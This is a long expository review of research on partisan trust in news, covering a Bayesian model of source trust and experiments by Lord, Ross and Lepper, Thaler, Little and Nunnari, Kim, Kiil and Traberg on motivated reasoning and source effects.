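Readers in the model never learn the truth about an issue directly. They judge a source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which may include direct experience. For example, a reader might compare reports of election fraud with what she saw at her polling place. The accuracy of a reader's reasoning, a, is its correlation with the truth, and its bias, b, is its correlation with the conservative position on each issue (negative for a liberal bias). A source likewise has an accuracy, α, and a bias, β. Readers know their reasoning is unreliable but wrongly believe it is unbiased.

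Over many issues, a reader learns how closely the source's reports correlate with her own conclusions. In the basic version of the model, that correlation is aα + bβ. Since she thinks her bias is zero, she attributes all of the agreement to accuracy and divides by a:

trust in the source = α + bβ ÷ a

If b is zero, she ends up trusting the source exactly as much as it deserves. Otherwise, she over-trusts sources that share her bias and under-trusts sources with the opposite bias. Because a is the divisor, the error grows as her own reasoning becomes less accurate.

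For example, a reader with a slight conservative bias (b = 0.1) and poor reasoning (a = 0.2) gives a trust of 0.75 to a right-leaning outlet with an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. She gives only 0.6 to a neutral outlet with an accuracy of 0.6, so she prefers the less accurate outlet. A reader with an equally slight liberal bias gives the right-leaning outlet 0.25. If both readers reasoned much better (a = 0.8), they would give it 0.56 and 0.44 respectively, and both would prefer the neutral outlet.

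When readers also know which position on each issue is conservative, both sides come to see a neutral source as biased against them. If they are unsure how good their own reasoning is, they may also become overconfident in it. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing sources from both sides can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

The model only partly supports the view that partisan trust is rational. Its readers update their beliefs faultlessly, but they start with a bias they cannot see, and Gentzkow and colleagues list motivated reasoning among its possible causes. Other possible causes don't involve wishes. For example, someone who went to good public schools may think more easily of the benefits of teachers' unions than of their costs. The model also shows that we can infer little about the size of a bias from the size of the gap in trust it causes.

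### The death penalty experiment

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports a well-known experiment on how partisans judge evidence. Of the 48 undergraduates who took part, half supported the death penalty and believed that it deterred murder, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not.

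One of the invented studies compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The psychologists varied which method supported which side, so that neither side had better evidence overall. Students on both sides still rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. After reading both, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed.

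Bayes' rule predicts the ratings of quality. Suppose a student is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and, as with the newspaper, thinks each study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. After reading both, she should give the study that supports her view a 53% chance of being sound and the one that opposes it a 13% chance.

The change in attitudes is harder to explain. In the same calculation the two studies cancel out, and the student should remain exactly 80% sure. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the two sides where they were, although one might expect mixed evidence to bring them together. Hahn and Harris (2014) discuss how experimenters' intuitions about what an unbiased person would do can differ from what the rule requires. The rule pushes the two sides further apart only if they also disagree about something else, such as which researchers to trust. For instance, a student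 who believes that most criminologists oppose the death penalty has reason to be impressed when one of them finds that it works. Lord, Ross and Lepper also relied on the students' own reports of how much their attitudes had changed, which is a weaker measure than comparing their answers before and after.

Many researchers have since argued that findings like these do not demonstrate motivated reasoning. Koehler (1993) found that scientists, too, rated research reports as higher quality when they agreed with the conclusions, and showed that a Bayesian could defend the pattern. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticised a common experimental design that randomly assigns people to congenial or uncongenial information. Information that suits a person's politics usually also fits what she already believes, so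 random assignment changes both at once. Druckman and McGrath (2019) made a similar case about opinion on climate change, where people who want to be accurate may disagree about which evidence is credible. Little (2025) treated the problem formally in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating*.

### Counting the same belief twice

Lord, Ross and Lepper had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that a physicist may reasonably distrust a new instrument because it gives the wrong speed for light. In their view, the students went wrong by judging evidence by its conclusion and then using that evidence to strengthen their belief in the conclusion.

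In the newspaper example, the Republican can justifiably raise her trust in the paper from 50% to 62% because its story fits her beliefs, and become 92% sure of the bribe. Her mistake would be to use the 62% to work out how much the same story should change her belief in the bribe, since that belief produced the figure. She would then treat the likelihood ratio as 4.2 instead of 3 and end up 94% sure. The Democrat, making the same mistake, would treat it as 1.8 and end up at 31% instead of 43%. These figures match those after two stories in the table, because each reader has reacted to one story as if she had read two.

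With mixed evidence, this mistake polarises people. A student who starts 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and double counts in this way with both studies ends up 90% sure. One who starts at 20% falls to 10%.

Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs, makes the objection on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project. The likelihood ratio should come from something other than the reader's priors. Readers whose priors wholly determine it cannot learn that they are wrong, and readers who mix their priors with valid criteria learn more slowly than they would from valid criteria alone. Kahan distinguishes this from politically motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so that they agree with those who share their outlook. People can double count evidence even for a conclusion they don't want, as when a voter who dreads that her candidate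 has lost double counts the evidence of the loss.

Experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann suggest that people judge arguments by their conclusions when they should not (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). Participants gave their views on eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated arguments for them. They rated good arguments above bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. In the third experiment, some left-wing and right-wing arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version whose conclusion supported their side.

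The Bayesian defence does not explain this result well. A reader of a scientific study cannot see every flaw, so a surprising conclusion is a useful sign that something may be wrong. But participants could see all of the evidence in the reordered arguments, and evidence that points both ways does not support a conclusion better just because that conclusion comes last. Some participants may have taken "a good argument" to mean partly "an argument for something true", which would make the effect look larger than it is. Even if they did misjudge the arguments, we cannot tell from the ratings whether they did so because of what they believed or what they wanted.

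### Why beliefs before and after cannot settle the cause

Researchers can measure what people believe before and after they read a report, then divide the odds afterwards by the odds before to get the likelihood ratio a reader used. The Republican who moved from 80% to 92% used a ratio of 3. But any change of belief corresponds to some ratio, so this calculation cannot show whether the ratio was right. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers would also have to know the true likelihood ratio.

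Michael Thaler's model in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) makes the difficulty exact. Thaler treats a motive as if it were an additional piece of evidence. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive

The motive term is 1 for someone with no preference and above 1 for someone who wants the claim to be true. Measuring beliefs before and after the report gives only the product of the likelihood ratio and the motive term. The Republican's 3 could be a likelihood ratio of 3 with no motive, a ratio of 1.5 doubled by wishful thinking, or an uninformative report's ratio of 1 tripled by wishful thinking.

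Even a reader who ignores unwelcome news may not be engaging in motivated reasoning. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that it may be rational to discard information that is far from one's prior beliefs, because it may seem less plausible. If the Democrat had given the bribe only a 1% chance, the story would have lowered her belief that the paper was accurate from 50% to 2%, and raised her belief in the bribe only to about 3%.

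The prior may itself reflect motivated reasoning. Suppose the evidence available to the Republican justified only even odds on the bribe, but she reached 80% because she dislikes the senator. If she then followed Bayes' rule, she would respond to the newspaper exactly as someone whose evidence justified 80% would. An experiment that measured only her response to the newspaper would not detect the bias in her prior.

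Asking readers how much they trust the source does not solve the problem either. In Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, people who want to believe something also adjust their other beliefs to make it plausible. A voter who wants to think well of a politician may decide that the newspapers criticising the politician are biased or poor. Her low opinion of those papers would then look like an honest reason to doubt them, even though she formed it because she wanted to think well of the politician.

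Researchers therefore need designs in which the two accounts make different predictions. Thaler does this in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) by fixing what a message is worth as evidence. Little and Nunnari change the order in which people receive information, which should make no difference to a Bayesian who ends up with the same facts.

### Whether the priors are warranted

A person can correctly use Bayes' rule to update a belief that was unreasonable to begin with. If the Republican's 80% came from years of one-sided news, she may over-trust the newspaper even though she made no mistake when she read it.

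Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds, and there are ten independent pieces of evidence about it. Five multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5 and five divide them by 1.5, so all ten should leave the reader at 50%. If an outlet publishes only the five that favour the claim, a reader who takes them at face value becomes 88% sure. A reader who knew that the outlet had examined all ten and suppressed the rest would stay at 50%.

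Whether the first reader over-trusts the outlet depends on what she could have known. If she had no sign that it was selective, her belief is false or badly founded, but her reasoning is not at fault. But partisan outlets usually have open critics, and most readers know that rival outlets exist. Little and Nunnari note that selective information need not mislead people who understand how it was selected, but that substantial evidence suggests people seldom do. Researchers call this failure selection neglect, and it leads to over-trust even without a political motive.

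One-sided reading is probably not the only source of partisan priors. Gentzkow and colleagues cite evidence that people's tendency to read only their own side's news has generally been limited, and in their model disagreement can be about as large without it. Disagreement in the model depends on the standard people use to judge sources. Readers have to take some standard on faith, because otherwise they could never learn which outlets to trust. That standard could be their own reasoning, their mother, the Bible, scientists or a particular news outlet. If it is a slanted outlet, they will trust accurate outlets less for disagreeing with it.

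A source can even gain trust from beliefs it created. After the first story, the Republican is 92% sure of the bribe and thinks the paper has a 62% chance of being accurate. Suppose the paper then repeats the story without any new reporting, as either kind of paper might. Neither figure should change. But if she has forgotten where her confidence came from and treats it as an independent check on the paper, she will raise her estimate that the paper is accurate to 75%.

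## Evidence that people believe what they want to be true

Since 2018, several researchers have tested for wishful thinking with experiments designed so that differences in prior beliefs would not affect the result. One economist sent people uninformative messages, a team of psychologists randomly assigned people a side to support, and political scientists varied the order of the facts or how hostile the setting was. Most found that motives distort judgment, but some found no distortion where many in the field had expected it.

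### Accuracy goals and directional goals

In her influential review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. People often have both. A voter who hears that her senator took a bribe may want to know the truth and also want him to be innocent. She engages in motivated reasoning if the directional goal affects how she handles the evidence.

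In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal can reject unwelcome evidence only if they find a plausible argument against it, which lets them keep thinking of themselves as objective (Kim, *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, 2025).

In politics, the directional goal that researchers discuss most is identity protection. For many people, belonging to a party is part of who they are, so a fact that embarrasses the party threatens their identity. Van der Linden and colleagues write that people who value their identity more than accuracy can come to believe and spread misinformation. People may also defend political values, such as equality or liberty, whichever party they support. In the United States, party and values are so closely correlated that researchers can hardly separate them, and *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* calls it an open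 question whether each has its own effect.

People can want a claim to be true even when it is bad news. For example, a Republican can want it to be true that murders rose under a Democratic president without wanting more murders.

### Thaler's experiment

Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* reports a June 2018 experiment in which participants answered a question about murder rates. They first read that some people thought President Obama had been soft on crime and that violence had risen, while others disagreed. They learned that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Obama took office, and then guessed the rate for 2016.

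Thaler asked participants to guess the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. They started with 100 points for each guess and lost one for every unit by which they missed the answer. Under this rule, guessing the median earns the most points on average. More points meant a better chance of a $10 bonus.

Each participant then received a message stating that the answer was greater than her guess, or that it was less. The message came from one of two sources, which the computer chose at random. True News always sent the correct message and Fake News always sent the wrong one:

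| | Answer is above her guess | Answer is below her guess |
|---|---|---|
| True News sends | "greater" | "less" |
| Fake News sends | "less" | "greater" |

Participants did not learn which source had sent the message. They stated the probability that the source was True News, in steps of 10%, and again earned more points for accuracy.

Suppose a Republican guesses 56, which was about the average for Republicans in the experiment, and receives the message "greater". True News would send this message if the rate is above 56, and Fake News would send it if the rate is below 56. She gives each possibility a 50% chance because 56 is her median. In her view, both sources were equally likely to send the message, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing about the source. The same is true if the message is "less".

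A Democrat who guesses 50 is in the same position, because her message is about her own guess. The design therefore works however much the two sides disagree about crime. It also rules out some ordinary errors of reasoning as explanations. For example, people who react too weakly to evidence should still trust both messages equally, because neither message contains any evidence.

In logarithms, Thaler's model of a motive as an extra piece of evidence becomes:

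logit a = logit p + φ × [m(True) − m(Fake)]

Logit means the natural logarithm of the odds. The participant's probability that the source is True News is p before she reads the message and a afterwards. The terms m(True) and m(Fake) measure how attractive she finds the belief that the message came from True News or from Fake News. Her susceptibility, φ (phi), is the weight that such wishes have in her reasoning. The likelihood ratio is 1 here, so its logarithm is zero and it drops out.

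For a Bayesian, φ is zero, so her trust in the source, a, equals p after either message. If a Republican has a positive φ and wants to believe that murders rose under Obama, her trust rises above p when she reads "greater" and falls below p when she reads "less". For a Democrat with a positive φ and the opposite wish, trust moves in the opposite direction.

### What Thaler found

Thaler recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 1,300 who finished, 987 passed checks of their attention and understanding. Thaler excluded 90 of them from most analyses because they rated the two parties equally. About 70% of the rest preferred the Democrats.

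On average, participants thought a congenial message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than an uncongenial one. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, refugees, gun laws and racial discrimination. It was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who rated the parties almost equally and about 14 points for someone who gave one party 100 out of 100 and the other zero.

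Participants also judged messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. They trusted political messages that suited their side 3.7 points more than neutral ones, and messages that went against it 4.8 points less. Partisans in this experiment therefore showed over-trust and under-trust to a similar degree.

An effect of 9 points could matter a great deal in the headline task. When Thaler repeated the analysis in log odds, congenial and uncongenial messages differed by 0.45. If the two kinds of message had equal and opposite effects, a wish multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.25, enough to move someone from 50% to 56% or 44%. By the formula for the threshold that gives the most correct answers, a difference of 0.45 would produce a partisan bias of about 1.1 at a discernment of 0.4, which is more than the 0.7 to 0.8 that researchers have measured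 with difficult partisan headlines. A wish of this strength would explain much less of the difference in ratings on a scale, because 9.1 points is just under a third of the 29-point gap in the ratings that Schwalbe and colleagues collected.

Participants also trusted Fake News 6.0 points more than True News. The murder question, whose correct answer was 53, illustrates why. A Republican who guessed 56 was too high, so Fake News would tell her the answer was greater than her guess, which she would want to believe, and True News would tell her it was less. The average Democrat guessed about 50, which was too low, so Fake News would say the answer was less, which the Democrat would want to believe, and True News would say it was greater.

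If people's errors come partly from past wishful thinking, they will tend to be wrong in the direction they prefer. A true message then points them back towards an answer they like less, and a false one points them further from the truth. Participants trusted Fake News more than True News only on topics where Thaler expected them to have a motive. They still trusted Fake News 3.4 points more after Thaler controlled for whether the message favoured their party, perhaps because people in the same party don't all want to believe the same things.

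In ordinary headline experiments, participants almost always rate true news higher than false news. Real headlines may be more or less plausible, whereas Thaler's messages gave participants no basis for judgment except their wishes. Thaler's results therefore don't show that people generally trust false news more than true news.

Half of the participants could revise their guesses after judging the message. They were more likely to follow a message if it was congenial, or if following it meant moving away from the average guess rather than towards it. Messages that contained no information about their source therefore pushed people's beliefs about crime, refugees and other topics further apart. Both differences disappeared once Thaler controlled for how much each participant trusted the message, which suggests that people changed their guesses because they believed it.

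The results also suggest that some of the disagreement between partisans before the experiment came from motivated reasoning. How much more a participant trusted pro-Republican messages than pro-Democratic ones accounted for 13% of the variation in how pro-Republican the initial guesses were. Age, gender, race, income and other non-political traits together accounted for 7%. These are correlations, and participants' initial beliefs may have influenced what they wanted to be true, as well as the reverse.

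Thaler repeated the experiment in July 2019 with 1,050 new participants, after preregistering the hypotheses. The main result held, but the effect was smaller. The gap in trust was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. Participants again trusted Fake News more than True News. Evidence that they revised their guesses in the congenial direction was weaker (p = 0.055), and the effect for the murder question was not statistically significant on its own.

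### Other explanations for Thaler's result

The argument that a Bayesian learns nothing assumes that the participant's guess is her median. If she gave her average belief instead, and thought very high murder rates more plausible than very low ones, she would no longer consider the two messages equally likely. Thaler also asked participants for upper and lower bounds on each guess. About a third of the guesses lay exactly halfway between the bounds, which suggests symmetrical beliefs, and the effect was about the same for those guesses as for the others.

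Participants could also have misreported their guesses to make the messages easier to judge. Someone certain that a number lies between 0 and 20 could guess 20 and then know that "less" is true. But in the first round participants did not know that a message would follow, and their guesses in that round were no more accurate than their later ones.

The name "Fake News" might have misled people. If they thought Fake News sent true and false messages at random, the prediction for a Bayesian would not change. But people who thought it was an outlet hostile to their party would have had good reason to suspect that uncongenial messages came from it, even without wishful thinking. They should also have found a congenial message from such an outlet especially informative, and changed their guesses more in response than their stated trust would suggest. Thaler found no sign of this on average, although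 the data were too imprecise to rule out that some people read the name this way.

Participants might also have given their party's preferred answer without believing it. Thaler argues that these people would already have given that answer in their first guess, so they would have had no reason to move further in the same direction after a congenial message. The evidence on revised guesses was weaker in the replication, which weakens this argument.

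The hardest alternative to exclude is that people guessed hastily and reconsidered when they saw the message. If reconsidering led Republicans to more Republican answers and Democrats to more Democratic ones, the first guess would not be the real median, and a Bayesian could rationally trust the congenial message more. Thaler found that participants spent about as long on congenial messages (14.6 seconds) as on uncongenial ones (14.8 seconds), so they did not linger over good news. But they could have reconsidered in their party's favour after both kinds of message. It is unclear whether that would count as a separate explanation, because people's wishes could also affect how they reconsider.

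### Giving people a side at random

Thaler neutralised differences in prior beliefs among people who already belonged to a party. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski instead created new groups whose members had no reason to know different things. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026) reports their two experiments, which included 1,411 American adults.

*Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which psychologists used a sham personality test as a pretext for assigning participants at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true, including one that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Members of each team had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their team's country, although the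 groups did not differ in prior knowledge.

Gawronski and colleagues had found a large partisan bias in American Democrats and Republicans, but the two groups may have known different facts before they took part, which could explain the bias. Random assignment makes this explanation very unlikely for the experiment's results in Spain and Greece. The experiment also shows that people do not need years of loyalty, or a hostile opponent, to favour their own side.

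However, it does not show how much of the bias in real politics comes from identity. The effect of identity could be larger in politics, because Democrats and Republicans care more about their parties than people care about a team they joined a few minutes ago. It could also be smaller, because partisans know more about politics than most Americans know about Greek Nobel Prizes, and people may be more willing to give their own team the benefit of the doubt when they know little about the subject.

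Participants may also have tried to do what they thought the researchers expected, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just joined Team Spain and then sees claims about Spain and Greece can easily guess that she is supposed to support Spain. If she believed the personality test, she might also have taken the assignment as a hint that she was somehow like the Spanish, which would give her a reason to like Spain even before any threat to her identity.

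### Changing the order of the facts

Little and Nunnari point out that people rarely receive a message that only indicates whether the truth lies above or below their best guess, and they wanted a test with more natural political information. Lilley and Wheaton had taken one step towards realism by comparing people's responses to information presented as fact with their responses to hypothetical information. Their theory was that people have less need to defend themselves against a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, particularly when it was unfavourable.

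Little and Nunnari relied on the principle that a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whatever order the information comes in. Suppose a Democrat learns that prominent Democrats support a ballot proposal and also reads an argument against it. If she wants her party to be right, she may dismiss the argument when she already knows where the party stands, but take it more seriously when she reads it first, before she knows that it is unwelcome. Her party's endorsement should then affect her final view more when it comes first.

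In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting for several offices in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal, either before or after the endorsements.

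Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal if their own party's politicians supported it than if the other party's did. They also rated arguments that matched their initial opinion about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Prior beliefs alone could explain both results.

Showing the endorsements first made no detectable difference to their effect. The estimated effect was slightly smaller, and the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 1 point. Participants were also no better at remembering arguments that suited their party when they knew its position beforehand.

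In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party endorsements and asked another 1,500 people to write arguments about three of the proposals. They randomly assigned each person to argue for or against, and offered a bonus for arguments that were more persuasive than another participant's. Some learned their side before reading four short pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards.

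This time it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading the information. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for a proposal ended up about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points.

Most of the 7-point gap could come from the effort of writing an argument, or from a wish to seem consistent with it. Those explanations apply to both groups, so they do not easily account for the extra 5 points. Little and Nunnari also asked for people's opinions after each piece of information. People who knew they would argue for a proposal became more favourable to it as they read, relative to those who knew they would argue against it. This shift accounts for about half of the extra 5 points. The rest may come from people moving towards their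 assigned side twice, once when they learned which side it was and again when they wrote the argument.

People who have to argue for a side may just be looking for points they can use, which is a sensible way to prepare, rather than wanting its claims to be true. Little and Nunnari found that participants were more likely to use a helpful point in their argument if they already knew their side when they read that point. But participants apparently did not allow for their one-sided reading when they formed an opinion, which is a form of selection neglect.

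The absence of an order effect in the first experiment does not rule out every kind of motivated reasoning. If participants reconsidered an argument after learning which party supported the proposal, they could have dismissed the argument then, and the order would not have mattered. The test also cannot detect wishes that had shaped people's prior beliefs. And the proposals were not strongly associated with either party, so participants had less reason to defend their party's position than they would on abortion or immigration.

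### Making partisans feel hostile

Kim's experiments were about the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), a health law that Democrats and Republicans had argued about for years. All the messages were about health costs because voters in both parties considered costs important. This made the two sides less likely to react differently just because they cared about different issues.

In the first experiment, in 2016, 1,514 Americans read either an unrelated message or evidence that the law was raising or reducing the growth of health costs. Evidence against the law made both Democrats and Republicans less favourable to it, and evidence for it made both more favourable. On average, the messages reduced the gap between the parties' attitudes by 4 percentage points.

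Kim also tested Kunda's idea that people need a plausible argument to reject unwelcome evidence, which should make weak evidence easier to dismiss. Weak evidence changed people's minds less, but this was equally true for both parties. People also didn't forget unwelcome evidence faster than welcome evidence. When Kim surveyed them about 80 and 160 days later, the effects of both had mostly faded.

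In a second experiment with 4,506 people in 2018, Kim tried to provoke resistance. Some participants wrote about why they preferred their own party and disliked the other, and the rest about why they were dissatisfied with their own. Everyone then read a message. Messages about the law came in a civil and an uncivil version. The uncivil version added insults to the same evidence, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

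Kim compared people who had criticised their own party and read a civil message with everyone who had encountered hostility in the writing task, the message or both:

| | Congenial evidence | Uncongenial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-hostile setting | 4 points | 6 points |
| Hostile setting | 7 points | 3 points |

The figures show how far the evidence moved people's attitudes in the direction it supported. Hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence and nearly doubled the effect of welcome evidence. People in hostile settings still moved somewhat toward the other side's view on average when given evidence for it, but the evidence now widened the gap between the parties by an average of 5 points.

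Because Kim assigned the settings at random, people in hostile and non-hostile settings had the same prior beliefs on average. The writing task with a civil message is a better test than the insults, because it may be rational to trust a writer less if she calls her opponents idiots. Among Republicans who read civil evidence in favour of the law, those who had criticised their own party became 6 points more favourable to it, while those who had criticised the Democrats did not change their attitudes.

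Kim did not include a group that skipped the writing task, so some of the difference may come from people who became unusually open-minded after criticising their own party. The first experiment suggests this was not the whole explanation, because people there accepted uncongenial evidence without doing a writing task. A simple demand effect also seems unlikely. If people had thought they were supposed to show loyalty, the writing task should have changed their stated opinion of the law even when they read an unrelated message, but it did not.

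### Whether people reject facts to avoid feeling bad

Many researchers have explained motivated reasoning as a way to manage emotions. In this account, people feel uncomfortable when a fact contradicts their political views, and they reject it to feel better. If this is right, people who can tolerate discomfort should accept more unwelcome facts.

*New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) describes three studies of more than 4,100 Danish voters, in which the political scientist Filip Kiil tested whether people believe what they want to be true. In the first, participants judged claims about immigration that Kiil attributed to left-wing or right-wing politicians. They were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe claims that supported their views. Participants who usually accepted unpleasant feelings without trying to escape them were just as likely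 as others to reject claims that opposed their views.

In the second study, all the claims were true and Kiil attributed them to Statistics Denmark, a non-partisan organisation. Half the participants first listened to a recording that taught them to notice unpleasant sensations and stop struggling against them. The recording made people more accepting of their feelings, but no more likely to believe facts that contradicted their position on immigration.

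Kiil also asked people how often they used reappraisal, which means thinking differently about a stressful situation to make it less upsetting. Reappraisal was unrelated to their judgments in the second study, and in the third, people who used it more had a slightly smaller partisan gap. Neither result suggests that reappraisal helps people explain away unwelcome facts.

These results are evidence against one explanation of motivated reasoning, but they do not show that people lack motives. A person could reject a claim out of loyalty to her side without feeling distressed by it, or she might have an automatic negative reaction that she doesn't notice and so can't manage. The 31-point gap may also come largely from prior beliefs, which the studies did not separate from wishes. In that case, calming people down would do little to reduce it.

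Kim's results are compatible with this. People may resist opponents' evidence because they feel hostile towards them, and learning to tolerate their own discomfort may not reduce that hostility.

### When wishes affect belief

The experiments' results are easier to reconcile if a motive biases people only when it is active while they judge the information. Thaler's political questions began by reminding participants what the two sides believed. Hubeny and colleagues had just assigned participants to teams. Little and Nunnari's participants who had to argue knew which side they had to defend, and Kim's had just written about what they disliked in the other party or were reading insults. By contrast, participants in Little and Nunnari's first experiment had no stake in the proposals, and those in Kim's first experiment read sober evidence about health costs. In those two experiments, neither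 a party's endorsement nor a controversial subject was enough to produce a measurable bias in how people used the evidence.

This explanation came after the results, and researchers have not yet tested it across all the tasks. One check would be to run Thaler's experiment without the reminders of the partisan dispute. If the gap in trust shrank, that would support the explanation.

The amount of evidence probably matters too. In Thaler's model, a wish multiplies the odds by the same factor however strong the evidence is, but it changes belief most when a person is unsure. A factor of 1.25 raises a belief of 50% to 56%, but a belief of 95% only to 96%. Thaler's messages and the statements about Spain and Greece left people with little to rely on except their wishes. Little and Nunnari suggest that confusion makes motivated reasoning more likely, and cite Exley and Kessler, who found that people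 make basic addition errors when the errors lead to more pleasant beliefs. Kim's comparison of weak and strong evidence does not support this idea, although even the weak messages contained several relevant facts.

The experiments that best isolate the effect of motives are also the most artificial. Thaler could identify a motive because the messages had no content, but readers of real news can consider whether a story is plausible, recognise the outlet and look for other reports. The 9-point gap is therefore good evidence that wishes affect belief, but a poor guide to the size of the effect when people read the news. Little and Nunnari used real arguments and politicians, but had to choose proposals without strong partisan associations, which excluded the issues people care about most.

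Experiments run in calm conditions may understate motivated reasoning. Kim argues that partisans can be open to persuasion in a civil survey but still often engage in motivated reasoning in daily life, where so much political information comes with insults and anger. A false story that also mocks the other party could be both easier to believe and harder to correct, since hostility made people in Kim's experiment more receptive to congenial evidence and less receptive to contrary evidence. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. They did not test this, and their participants were ordinary Americans who had to argue for a few minutes about proposals they had probably never thought about before.

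## How the name of the source changes belief

Many of the experiments described so far showed people headlines without a source, but news usually comes from a named source, such as an outlet, a politician or the friend who passed it on. Suppose Fox News reports that a Democratic senator took a bribe, and a Republican viewer believes it. She may believe it because the claim suits her politics (a congenial claim), because Fox is on her side (a congenial source), or because Fox's past reports on corruption proved right (a source with a good record). These reasons often occur together, since partisan outlets mostly publish what their audience agrees with, and people rate an outlet's record more highly when they agree with the outlet.

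Under Bayes' rule, a viewer should trust Fox more if it has a good record of accuracy. If she trusts it for its politics instead, she over-trusts it unless its politics indicate how accurate it is.

### Changing the name and keeping the text

Researchers separate the effect of the source from that of the claim by giving everyone the same text and randomly varying the name above it. If Republicans believe the text more under Fox's name than under CNN's, the difference comes from the name.

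Comparing belief in statements with and without the source's name does not separate the effect of the source's politics from the effect of its record. *Processing political misinformation* (2017), for example, tested true and false statements from Donald Trump's campaign, with or without his name. His name made Democrats believe the statements less and his Republican supporters believe them more, while other Republicans changed less. A Democrat who had read many fact-checks of Trump's speeches, however, had a reason to doubt him that did not depend on party.

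Some researchers invent outlets so that they can vary political leaning and reliability independently. They tell participants how each outlet leans and how reliable it is, but readers normally have to work this out for themselves.

### Evidence that the name matters

Cecilie Traberg and Sander van der Linden (2022), in *Birds of a feather are persuaded together*, found that Americans were more likely to believe misinformation when it appeared under the name of an outlet that shared their politics. Participants also rated such outlets as more credible, and these ratings statistically accounted for the effect of shared politics. This suggests that people trust their own side's outlets because they think them accurate, not simply out of loyalty, though loyalty may have shaped the ratings.

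*The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 20,477 participants in total. Two of the experiments were about news outlets. In the larger of these, 10,541 people rated the reliability of misleading headlines shown under the name of a real liberal or conservative outlet, or under no name. They rated the headlines 0.19 standard deviations more reliable under an outlet from their own political side than under one from the other side. For true headlines, the gap was 0.33 standard deviations.

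In the other experiment, 790 liberals and conservatives read a description of an invented outlet and saw a graphic that rated its slant and credibility. They judged misleading headlines 0.44 standard deviations more reliable when the outlet shared their politics, and 1.55 standard deviations more reliable when it was described as credible. Shared politics had a large effect when the outlet was described as credible (0.80) and a small, statistically uncertain effect when it was not (0.24, p = 0.07).

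Traberg and colleagues conclude that people do not fall for misinformation from a source that lacks credibility simply because it shares their politics. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the effect of 0.24 only narrowly missed significance and shared politics may still have had an effect. Ratings for the discredited outlets were also already so low that politics had less room to change them. The 1.55 figure overstates how much an outlet's record matters in daily life, since few readers see a reliability meter next to the news, and participants who have just looked at one can guess that the researchers expect them to use it.

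### Favouring one's own side or doubting the other

In the experiment with real outlets, naming an outlet from the other side did not make misleading headlines less believable than naming no outlet. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, found the same among 657 people who were about to play a game that teaches players to recognise manipulation. Before the game, they rated the reliability of misleading headlines at an average of 3.36 under an outlet from their own side, 3.02 under one from the other side and 2.91 under no name. The researchers took this to mean that the effect comes from seeing an outlet from one's own side.

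Their data could also mean that the partisan part of the effect is mainly distrust of opponents. Participants also rated how each outlet leaned, and headlines under outlets they placed exactly in the middle scored 3.40, as high as those from their own side. A well-known name may therefore make any headline more believable, while outlets from the other side may lose most of that advantage. The comparison is tentative because participants classified the outlets themselves, and those who see The New York Times as neutral probably differ in other ways from those who do not. The sample also leaned liberal, and participants found headlines under left-leaning outlets such as The New York Times more reliable than those under right-leaning ones such as Fox News, so part of the gap between own-side and other-side outlets may reflect differences between the particular outlets.

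### Evidence that the name matters little

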